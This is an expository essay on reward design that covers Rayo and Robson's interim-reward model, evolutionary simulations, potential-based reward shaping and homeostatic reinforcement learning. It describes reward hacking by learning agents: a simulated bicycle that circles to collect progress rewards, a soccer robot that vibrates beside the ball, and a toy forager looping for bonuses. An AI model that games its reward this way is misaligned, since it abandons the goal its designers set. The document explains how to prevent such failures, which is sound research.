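The agent in Rayo and Robson's model lacks the designer's evidence but interprets its own correctly, and it chooses an amount instead of accepting or rejecting an option. Suppose the forager is deciding how many grams of fat, x, to put on before winter. The ideal amount, σ, depends on how hard the winter will be, which nobody knows in autumn. With too little fat it may starve, and with too much it may be too slow to escape the hawk. Writing F for fitness (Rayo and Robson use y), let

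F = −(x − σ)²

so that the best possible score is zero and an error of 3 grams costs 9 points.

Here the designer's clue, s, sums up generations of past winters, and the forager's own clue, t, comes from this autumn's weather. Each clue is equal to σ plus a random error that averages zero. The variance of the error, which is the average of its square, is vs for the designer's clue and vt for the forager's. If the errors are independent and there is no other evidence about σ, the best choice is a weighted average of the two clues:

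x = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/vs) / (1/vs + 1/vt)

The inverse of a variance measures how precise a clue is, so λ is the designer's share of the total precision.

The forager does not know s and cannot calculate this average. But the designer can get it to make the same choice by giving it the utility function

U = F − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

The second term is the interim reward, here a penalty for being fatter or thinner than s. The forager feels uncomfortable when its weight is far from s, and it balances this discomfort against what it expects of the coming winter. It can do this without knowing about past winters. The coefficient on the penalty, λ/(1 − λ), equals vt/vs, which is how many times noisier the forager's clue is than the designer's.

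Let vs be 1 and vt be 4, and suppose past winters suggest 10 grams while this autumn's weather suggests 13. Then λ is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the weight is 4. Judging by the weather alone, the forager expects its fitness to be highest at 13 grams, so it maximises

−(x − 13)² − 4(x − 10)²

The maximum is at x = 10.6, where (x − 13) + 4(x − 10) = 0. This equals 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13, the best choice given both clues. A forager that cared only about fitness would pick 13.

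If the amount of fat indicated by the weather had been 7 grams instead, the same penalty would have moved the forager up to 9.4 grams. The interim reward discourages fat in one autumn and encourages it in the next, so it cannot measure how valuable fat is.

The squares and averages are convenient but not essential. Rayo and Robson prove that fitness plus a term depending only on the action and s is enough in a much wider class of cases. The main conditions are that higher clues indicate a higher σ and that a higher σ makes doing more worthwhile. If the agent chooses several things at once, doing more of one must not reduce the benefit of doing more of another.

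A hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, illustrates the weight λ. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers have to cross so many, but hikers worry more about polar bears. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so inherited information about bears is precise compared with what they could learn on the spot. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on the place and the day. On this account, λ is high for bears and low for rivers.

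Rayo and Robson also extend the model to an agent that can watch a neighbour. In the fat example, suppose a neighbour has the same designer's clue, an equally noisy clue of its own and the right interim reward. The neighbour's choice then combines both clues, so a second forager should treat it as strong evidence. The second forager's best utility function penalises departures from the neighbour's choice with a weight of 5. If the neighbour settles on 10.6 grams and the second forager's own clue is 13, the second forager should choose 11.

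The more precise the designer's clue, the more closely the second agent should follow the first. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys, which are not born afraid of snakes or flowers. The monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes when they see another monkey react fearfully to one, but are much harder to teach to fear flowers in the same way. These monkeys seem to be born ready to learn a fear of snakes from others.

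### When the agent becomes better informed

The right weight depends on how much the agent knows, so it should change as the agent learns. Suppose the forager gets better at judging the weather, so that the variance of its clue falls from 4 to 0.25. Its clue is now four times as precise as the designer's, and λ falls to 0.2. With clues of 10 and 13, the best choice is now 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 13 = 12.4, and the weight on the penalty should drop from 4 to 0.25. If the designer has fixed the weight at 4, the forager still chooses 10.6.

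The table gives the average squared error in grams over many winters, which is also the average loss of fitness.

| Variance of the forager's clue | No interim reward | Weight fixed at 4 | Weight adjusted to the forager's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The penalty cut the forager's losses by 80% when the forager was ignorant, but now that the forager is well informed, it more than doubles them compared with no interim reward. The fixed penalty starts to do harm once the variance of the forager's clue drops below about 0.67. At that point the clue is only one and a half times as precise as the designer's, so the forager does not have to know much before the interim reward becomes a distortion.

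Rayo and Robson's model covers a single decision, so it does not include this kind of learning. They warn that weights suited to hunter-gatherers may be wrong in modern conditions, where people have contraception. A designer who expects the agent to learn could make the weight shrink with experience, but would need to know roughly how fast the agent's judgement improves.

Small mistakes in the weight matter little in this example. When the variance of the forager's clue is 4, using a weight of 3 instead of 4 raises the average loss only from 0.80 to 0.81. How much such mistakes matter depends on the shape of the fitness function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment in which adding even a slight reward for means to the reward for ends leads to very poor results.

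### Do more valuable actions get larger rewards?

Interim rewards that correct errors may still depend on how valuable an action is. Rayo and Robson have stated their claim in stronger and weaker forms. In slides from May 2012, they said that the utility of an action does not depend only on its value for fitness. In the abstract of a 2014 revision, they wrote that the preference for an outcome is "determined by the individual's degree of ignorance regarding its significance". Another abstract of the same work, in the Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam*, gives a weaker version in which both the significance and the ignorance matter.

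Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, object to the strong version. They accept what they call the gap theory, which is that rewards fill the gap between an agent's predictions and the true odds, but they deny that reward and fitness must therefore be uncorrelated. That follows only if the agent's errors are unrelated to the value of its actions. Agents might instead be cautious, underestimating good actions and overestimating bad ones, in which case filling the gap would take a positive reward for good actions and a negative one for bad actions.

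This example gives Korb and Brumley's conclusion only weak support. An agent that thinks a good action is half as good as it is, and a bad action half as bad, will still accept the first and reject the second, so by Proposition 1 it needs no correction. But the formula y = a/b supports their conclusion in another way. If b stays the same, y rises with a, and a tends to be higher for more valuable actions. Samuelson and Swinkels make the same point, and add that a strong urge to flee from dangerous animals is therefore unsurprising. They claim that reward is not proportional to value, but the two can still be correlated.

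Korb and Brumley also make an evolutionary argument, which they acknowledge is speculative. They suggest that animals acted on feelings before they could predict anything. Animals whose feelings favoured harmful actions would have died out, so by the time prediction evolved, pleasant actions were already mostly useful.

The simulation built to test this view starts with 40 agents on a grid of 41 by 41 squares that wraps around at the edges. Each agent inherits an interim reward, y, for an action A, and has an estimate p′ of the chance that A will lead to reproduction and an estimate q′ of the same chance for the alternative. It chooses A if p′ − q′ + y is greater than zero. If its action succeeds, it places one offspring on a neighbouring square, unless that square is occupied. The offspring inherits the parent's y with a small random mutation.

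In the first experiment, only y could evolve. Korb and Brumley ran each set-up 30 times, for 501 steps per run, and measured the correlation between an agent's y and its number of offspring.

| True chances (A, alternative) | Agents' estimates (A, alternative) | Average correlation, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.20 | −0.0125 ± 0.0063 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | −0.0002 ± 0.0067 |
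| 0.20, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.14 | +0.0120 ± 0.0074 |

The negative and positive correlations are both statistically significant, which refutes a claim that no correlation can ever arise. But they are tiny, and a correlation of 0.012 means that differences in y account for about 0.015% of the variation in offspring. They are this small partly because they peaked early in each run and then shrank as the agents became genetically more alike.

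Korb and Brumley attribute the positive correlation to agents underestimating A. But in that set-up the agents underestimate both actions by 0.01, so their estimates still differ by the true amount, 0.05, and there is no error in the comparison for y to correct. A simpler explanation is that A is the better action there, and agents with a strongly negative y avoid it and have fewer offspring.

The experiment also compares individuals that differ in how much they like one action. Testing whether more valuable actions carry larger rewards would require agents that have a separate reward for each of many actions.

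In the second experiment, both y and the agents' estimates could evolve. Among agents that initially underestimated A, y reached an average of 0.63 when both could evolve from the start. It reached 0.84 when the estimates could not evolve until step 150, but only 0.40 when y could not evolve until then. The order was the same when the initial estimates were accurate or too high. This fits Korb and Brumley's account of feelings that come first and persist after prediction improves, although y also has less time to grow when it starts evolving later.

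These values are weak evidence of how large an interim reward should be, because p and q stayed fixed throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels set this case aside as trivial. If A is always the better action, any y large enough to make an agent choose A works equally well. Testing the size would require p and q to vary from one occasion to the next, so that agents with too large a reward would sometimes choose A when they should not.

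## Adding interim rewards without changing the best policy

The rules for setting the size of an interim reward require the designer to know what the agent gets wrong. Computer scientists have found a way to avoid this requirement in reward shaping, which means adding rewards to the original ones to speed or guide learning. If the added rewards take one particular form, the best policy stays the same however large they are. That form also explains two early failures, in which agents collected their interim rewards and ignored the goal.

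### The bicycle and the ball

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. An untrained program would almost never reach the target by chance, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the target, but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their description, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the target and lost none on the rest.

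In the second case, described in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, explains that the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighed the reward for scoring. Neither account gives the size of the rewards or the length of the training.

One remedy is to make the interim rewards too small to outweigh the reward for the final goal. Andre and Teller (1999) did this in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, where they evolved a simulated soccer team. They scored each team on a list of achievements, each worth more than all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking it in hundredths, goals in whole points and the result of the match in tens. Once a team could score goals, the minor achievements hardly affected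 its rank.

This worked because the scores for minor items were capped. Kicking more often, for example, could not raise a player's kicking score above a fixed maximum. But when an agent earns an uncapped bonus at every touch, even a small bonus can add up to more than the reward for the goal.

### A bonus in a three-cell world

Suppose a forager lives in a row of three cells: A, B and the goal. It moves one cell per step. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. To draw the forager toward the goal, the designer adds a bonus, b, each time the forager enters B.

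From B, the forager can go on to the goal for 10, or it can step back to A and return to B for another bonus. If it does this forever, the bonuses arrive on its second move, its fourth, its sixth and so on, and their discounted total is

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²)

This is more than 10 whenever b is greater than 10(1 − γ²)/γ. With γ = 0.9, any bonus above 2.11 keeps the forager from the goal. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.20 because a more patient forager gives more weight to later bonuses.

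Giving the bonus only once would stop the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which path the agent prefers. Suppose the forager and a bush beside it are each one step from the goal, and the designer offers a one-time bonus of 2 for visiting the bush. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 10 and the detour is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the forager takes the detour and reaches the goal a step later.

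### Taking back the reward for lost progress

The bicycle program and the forager both kept their reward for progress after undoing the progress. The solution is to charge for the way back. The designer gives each state a number, Φ(s), that says how promising it is. This is the potential function. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

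The interim reward F is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding F to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any potential function Φ.

In the three-cell world, let γ be 0.9, Φ(B) be 3, and Φ be zero in A and at the goal. Entering B from A now gives a reward of 2.7 (0.9 × 3), and going from B to the goal gives 7 (10 − 3). Stepping back from B to A gives −3, and returning to B gives 2.7 one step later, which is discounted to 2.43. Each loop from B therefore loses 0.57, and looping forever is worth −3.

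| Reward | Value of going on from B | Value of looping from B | Advantage of going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bonus of 3 for entering B | 10 | 14.2 | −4.2 |
| Potential of 3 at B | 7 | −3 | 10 |

The potential lowers both values by 3, so it doesn't change which is higher. Using a potential also removes the incentive to detour to the bush. If the bush has a potential of 2 and the other states have none, the detour earns 1.8 on the first step and 10 − 2 = 8 on the second. Its total value is 1.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 9, the same as without shaping.

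### Why it works

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, after multiplying by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does every later pair. Only the two ends of the sum survive:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in the end state, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total is the same. In both cases the total depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can change it.

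Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) state in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a potential shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the proof also holds for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, because the cancellation happens along every possible path.

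Parr notes that people sometimes leave γ out of the formula and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is harmless when γ is 1, but otherwise the terms no longer cancel exactly. Suppose Φ(B) is 30 in the three-cell world, with γ still 0.9. Under the plain difference, going on is worth 10 − 30 = −20 and looping is worth −15.8, so the forager loops. Under the correct formula, going on is still worth −20 but looping is worth −30, so the forager goes on.

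### The potential of an end state

The potential has to be zero in every end state, a condition that several later papers credit to Marek Grześ (2017). Müller and Kudenko (2025) give the intuition in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted on its next move, but an end state has no next move, so any potential added there would never be subtracted.

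The harmful bonus in the three-cell world shows what happens when the potential at the goal isn't zero. Let Φ be −15.8 in A and at the goal, and −14.2 in B. The formula then gives a reward of 3 for entering B and nothing for leaving it in either direction, which is the bonus that trapped the forager. Changing only the goal's potential to zero would give the forager an extra 14.2 on arrival, enough to make up for all the bonuses it gives up by leaving the loop. Going on to the goal would again be better than staying in the loop, by 10.

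Training runs often have a time limit, and researchers differ on what potential to give the last state before the cut-off. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the state's ordinary potential, because the episode has not actually ended, and accept a small error. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the error in any policy's return is at most about 4% of the largest potential. Over a 90-step winter it could be as much as 40%, so the forager's designer should make sure the potential is zero on the last day.

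### Other rewards that preserve the best policy

Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward of any other form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer assumes something about the world.

The case without discounting shows why. The extra rewards around any loop must sum to zero. If the sum is positive, then in some world the agent does better by going around the loop than by reaching the goal. A negative sum makes the agent avoid the loop, even in a world where following it was the best thing to do. When every loop sums to zero, the extra reward for getting from one state to another is the same by every route, so it can be written as the difference between the two states' potentials.

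A designer who knows something about the world can add a wider range of interim rewards without changing the best policy. In the three-cell world with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 for entering B makes looping worth 4.7. The forager still prefers the goal, but by 5.3 instead of 10. Any potential would leave this advantage at exactly 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

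*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that uses this freedom. ADOPS starts with any interim reward the designer chooses and keeps separate estimates of the future original reward and the future interim reward. It changes the interim reward only where that reward would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse. In the three-cell world, it could leave a bonus of 1 unchanged but would have to correct a bonus of 3.

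In tests on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, ADOPS did better than an unmodified bonus for exploring. Earlier methods that turned this bonus into a potential-based reward did not. However, ADOPS depends on knowing which actions are best under the original reward. The ideal version uses the true values, but an agent that is still learning has only estimates, which are least reliable at the start, when it most needs guidance.

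### Potentials that change over time

A designer may want to revise the potential while the agent is learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the formula uses the potential at the time the agent reaches each state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent reached s, and t′ the time at which it reached s′. If the designer raises Φ(B) from 3 to 5 while the forager is in B, the forager still loses 3 when it leaves, because the potential was 3 when it arrived. The terms therefore cancel as before.

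A later method tried to turn any advice into a potential, which the agent would learn as it went along. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof that this method preserves the best policy. The method's potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the term left over after the cancellation can differ between actions, and the agent may choose the wrong one. The researchers derived a correction that restores the best policy, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning.

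Their alternative is to let the advice influence the agent's choices directly at first and then reduce its weight to zero. Bad advice then does only temporary harm, provided the agent has enough time afterward to learn from the original reward. A forager with 90 days to live would have too little time left if it followed bad advice for 80 of them.

### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent trained with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the original reward but starts with Φ as its value estimates.

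In the three-cell world, a forager that receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero has the same error on every move as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with an estimate of 3 for B. If the first forager steps back from B to A, it receives −3 where it expected 0, so its error is −3. The second receives nothing and lands in a cell it values at 0, having expected 3, so its error is also −3. For both, the error is 2.7 when moving from A to B and 7 when moving from B to the goal.

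This sets potential-based rewards apart from built-in tastes, such as a liking for sweetness, which learning does not remove. A potential gives a forager an initial hunch about which places are good, and enough experience will correct it. The designer does not have to calculate the right size for the reward, but also cannot use it to permanently overrule a mistaken belief. The equivalence holds for a fixed potential but, as Müller and Kudenko note, not for one that changes over time.

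The best first guess for Φ is the true value of each state under the best policy, which with γ = 0.9 is 9 for A and 10 for B. With these values, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and moving from B to the goal earns 10 − 10 = 0. Stepping back from B to A earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. Because every correct move earns zero and every mistake earns less, the forager can judge a move by its immediate reward, without waiting for value to spread back from the goal.

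A designer who knew these values would hardly need the agent to learn, but a rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes one for a task in which the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. If the whole trip takes about t steps, an agent with n flags has roughly t(5 − n − 0.5)/5 steps left, and the potential is the negative of that number. With t = 50, the potential rises from −45 to −35 when the agent collects the first flag.

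### The scale and offset of a potential

Every potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. Even a sensible potential can have the wrong scale. Take the forager that had to make ten correct choices to reach the hollow tree, and suppose survival is worth 1 and the potential rises by 1 with each correct choice. After nine choices the potential is 9, so the tenth gives a reward of 1 − 9 = −8. Staying put is worse in the long run, but a beginner whose estimates are still at zero sees only the large penalty for the last step. If the potential rises by 0.1 each time instead, the last step gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Müller and Kudenko derive a general limit for agents whose estimates start at zero and that receive reward only at the goal. The potential should stay below that reward.

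Large positive potentials also penalise slow progress. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, a step that raises the potential to 50.5 earns 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, so the forager receives a small penalty for moving in the right direction. With negative potentials, a small step backwards can earn a small reward.

The agent's starting estimates also affect how quickly it learns. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. With starting estimates of zero, it soon found a good route, but with estimates of 1 or −1, it had not settled on one after 100,000 steps. When the estimates are too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent keeps trying the others. When they are too low, the first action it tries looks better than the ones it has not tried, even if it is a mistake.

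Their solution is to add a constant c to the potential of every state except the end states. This lowers the reward for each ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and the reward for the final step by c. The best policy does not change, and the designer can choose c so that good steps come out above the starting estimate and bad ones below it. But the final step may now carry a large reward or penalty whether the ending is good or bad, so an agent early in learning may rush into any end state it finds, or avoid them all, including the goal.

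### Getting the potential from a vision-language model

Writing a potential by hand takes knowledge of the task. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) get one from a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images. They show the model two pictures of a simulated robot arm, describe the task in a sentence and ask which picture is closer to success. They train a second program on many such answers to score any picture, and use the score as the potential. Scores range from 0 to 0.9, which keeps them below the reward of 1 for success. As the robot learns, it reaches new situations, the model compares new pictures and the potential changes.

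They used small models, which were often wrong. To measure how often, they had the models compare 10,000 pairs of pictures for each task. Always picking the first picture would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct answers | Learning, compared with reward for success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | faster |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70.2% | faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | faster |
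| Press a button | 59.4% | faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly better |

On the button task, the robot also learned faster than with a detailed hand-designed reward, which was not potential-based and could lead the robot to a worse policy. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned scores directly to the reward instead of using them as a potential, the robot did about as well on the window and the microwave, but mistaken scores interfered with its learning on the button, the burner and the light switch.

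They also replaced the model with labels of known accuracy on the door task and ran each version 20 times. Even when every label was wrong, the robot learned to open the door, as expected from the theorem. More surprisingly, it did better than a robot with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the false guidance made it explore more. Some of the benefit in the other experiments may therefore have come from extra exploration rather than the model's judgement.

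### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for programs that recommend medical treatment, argues that when the original reward is based on patient deaths, the guarantee is valuable only if that reward already defines ideal care. The paper keeps the form of a potential, as a measure of the patient's health, but uses it to redesign the reward.

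The theorem also assumes that the agent adds up its rewards exactly as the formula requires. Real programs may rescale their rewards during training or learn from stored records of earlier steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists both among the features designers have to check before relying on the guarantee. Müller and Kudenko's robot, for example, has to recalculate the shaping rewards in its memory each time the potential changes.

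A bounded agent, whose lifetime, memory, senses or planning are too limited to find the best policy, benefits little from an interim reward that preserves that policy. It may do better with one that changes the best policy.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agent does while it is learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents could see only a small area around them. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and another on the length of the shortest safe path. Both were negative and rose towards zero as the agent got closer.

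The shortest-path potential sped up learning, but the straight-line potential produced no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. The end-state rule helps to explain the deaths, because it requires the potential to be zero in the lava as well as at the goal. A program halfway across, where the straight-line potential is about −0.5, therefore gained about 0.5 by stepping into the lava, while the best step towards the goal gained only about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the program dies or reaches the goal, and a program that dies misses the reward for reaching the goal. But a program that has never reached the goal has not yet learned to expect that reward.

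A bonus that was not potential-based did more harm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave some programs a reward for every increase in potential and no penalty for a decrease, as in the bicycle experiment. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2 in total, while reaching the goal was worth less than 1. None of the 20 programs with this bonus learned the task.

Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed. On a similar grid with a wall instead of lava, some programs with the narrower field of view moved in loops and never learned to reach the goal. The cause of the loops remains unknown. It seemed likely to be the small reward that a negative potential gives on every step, even when a program only turns on the spot or bumps into the wall, but adding a constant to the potential to turn this reward into a penalty did not stop the loops.

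A potential that leads the winter forager straight across open ground to the berries is dangerous, because the forager has only one life in which to learn.

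## Rewarding food and mating

A fixed reward per berry gives a forager as much reason to eat when it is full as when it is starving. A better reward would shrink as the forager fills up and fall to zero once it has enough.

### Hull's drive reduction

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce a drive, a pressure to act that comes from a bodily need. Food rewards a hungry animal by reducing its hunger, and stops rewarding it once the hunger is gone. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics found several things it could not explain. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses three of them. Animals often act before they have a need, for example by eating before their energy runs low. They will work for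 a light that predicts food, although the light does not reduce any drive. Food injected into a vein does not reward them, although it reduces the need.

They solve the first two problems by using drive reduction only to calculate the reward and leaving the rest to reinforcement learning. The light then acquires value in the same way as the stream on the way to the thicket.

Learning can also explain actions that seem to make things worse. In one experiment, rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day but had disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. On Hull's theory, warming a body that is already at the right temperature should be unrewarding. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated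 agents learned to warm up in advance because it reduced their total deviation from the right temperature over the following day.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body as a list of levels, such as energy, water and temperature. Each level h has a set point h*, which is its ideal value. The drive is a measure of how far the whole body is from its set points:

D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

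The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. If a meal changes the body's state from H to H + K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the forager's set point for energy is 10 units and a meal provides 4. Let n be 4 and m be 2, and ignore every other need for now. The drive is then the square of the distance from the set point.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
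|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal gives a starving forager a reward of 48 and a full one a reward of -16. In this example, a meal is rewarding only if the forager's deficit is more than half the size of the meal. Waiting also brings a penalty, because burning one unit of energy gives the forager a reward of -1 when it starts out full and -15 when it is down to its last 3 units.

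The reward also depends on the size of the meal. For a forager with 6 units, a meal of 2 is worth 12, a meal of 4 is worth 16 and a meal of 8 is worth nothing. Some earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two kinds of model by offering slightly hungry animals very large portions.

The curve also makes the forager cautious. A guaranteed meal of 2 units is worth 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 8 on average. This caution suits an animal that can survive many small shortages but not one large one.

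When n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, each need reduces the reward for meeting the others. Suppose the forager is 4 units short of energy and 8 units short of water. Its drive is √(4⁴ + 8⁴), or about 66. A meal of 4 units removes the hunger and leaves a drive of 64, so the meal is worth about 2, compared with 16 if the forager were not thirsty. A very thirsty forager will therefore go to the stream first, without the designer having to rank food and water. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

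### How this differs from a potential

A fall in drive looks very much like potential-based shaping, in which the reward is a discounted difference between the potentials of two states. If the designer sets the potential to −D, the shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is D(s) − γD(s′). The homeostatic reward is D(s) − D(s′), without the γ. The two are equal when γ is 1, or when the move ends exactly at the set point. Otherwise

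homeostatic reward = shaping reward − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The last term is a penalty for every step the forager spends away from its set point, and it makes the forager prefer eating. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a forager with 6 units can either eat now and stay full or remain at 6 units forever. The shaping reward gives 16 for eating and 1.6 per step for staying hungry, which also adds up to 16 after discounting. It therefore gives the forager no new preference, as the theorem about potentials requires. The homeostatic reward gives 16 for eating and nothing for staying hungry.

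Leaving out γ is a mistake when the aim is to preserve an existing goal, but here the reward is supposed to create one. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any path that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The forager cannot change D₀, so the way to get the most reward is to keep the drive as low as possible for as long as possible. If γ is 1, the second term disappears and every path to the set point earns the same. A forager that starved from 6 units down to 2 before eating its fill would earn −48 + 64 = 16, exactly as much as one that ate at once. With γ = 0.9 the detour through near-starvation earns only 9.6.

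Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards in order to keep their bodies stable.

The proof does not cover paths that end in death, where the reward has a serious gap. Suppose the forager is full, burns 4 units and eats them back. It receives −16 and then 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, a net loss of 1.6. A forager that the hawk kills while it is full receives nothing more, so by this measure it does better than one that lives on. The formula rewards a stable body but not staying alive. A designer could add a penalty for injury, or treat injury as another deviation from a set point, but the forager would still need its inborn fear of the hawk's shadow.

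Starvation is easier to learn about because it comes on gradually. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point with no knowledge and could move one unit up or down at each step. An agent choosing at random rarely moves the same way many times in a row, and each step in the wrong direction makes it less likely to repeat that step. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 steps, none got more than 61 units from the set point. These agents could always turn back, but the winter forager loses energy whatever it does and may find no food when it decides to eat.

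### Eating without need

Animals sometimes eat when doing so meets no need. They like saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy, and people with binge-eating disorder eat compulsively when they are not hungry. Injected food, by contrast, meets a need without being rewarding.

An experiment with water separates the two effects. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one. For one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals quickly learned to peck it and stopped as their thirst faded. For the other group, it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, and these animals never learned to peck it. Yet when animals received water by both routes, they stopped once they had enough in total.

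Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate of what a meal will do, based on taste and smell, while the meal's actual contents determine when the need ends. The estimate is immediate, so a forager does not have to wait for digestion to learn whether a berry was worth eating. But the reward can be wrong when the estimate is wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes like something that would reduce hunger, or water delivered through a stomach tube, which is not tasted at all. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to salt, where the response of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, depends on both need and taste.

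A mistaken estimate does not explain why animals overeat rich food that really does contain energy. For this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, which very tasty food provides at any level of hunger:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Let T be 24 in the example. A full forager now gets −16 + 24 = 8 for a meal of 4 units, so it eats and reaches 14. Another meal would earn −48 + 24 = −24, so it stops. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), which is 3 units here. The shift is larger when the food contains less energy. If each mouthful provides 1 unit and the bonus is still 24, the forager behaves as if its set point were 22.

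Simulated agents that received a fixed bonus for sweetness settled above their set point, while agents given ordinary food settled at it. This is weak evidence for the theory, because Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus to produce overeating. The result still shows designers how such a bonus can undermine a reward that depends on need.

### Food rewards that evolved

The form of a homeostatic reward comes from theory, but simulations can test what rewards selection produces. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that learning can only improve an animal's behaviour if the animal has an inborn way of judging how its actions affect its reproduction, and that this way of judging must evolve together with the behaviour. Ackley and Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992) is an early work on the subject. The review *Learning and evolution*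 cites their research for the idea that evolution can turn what an agent senses into a reward signal the agent generates for itself.

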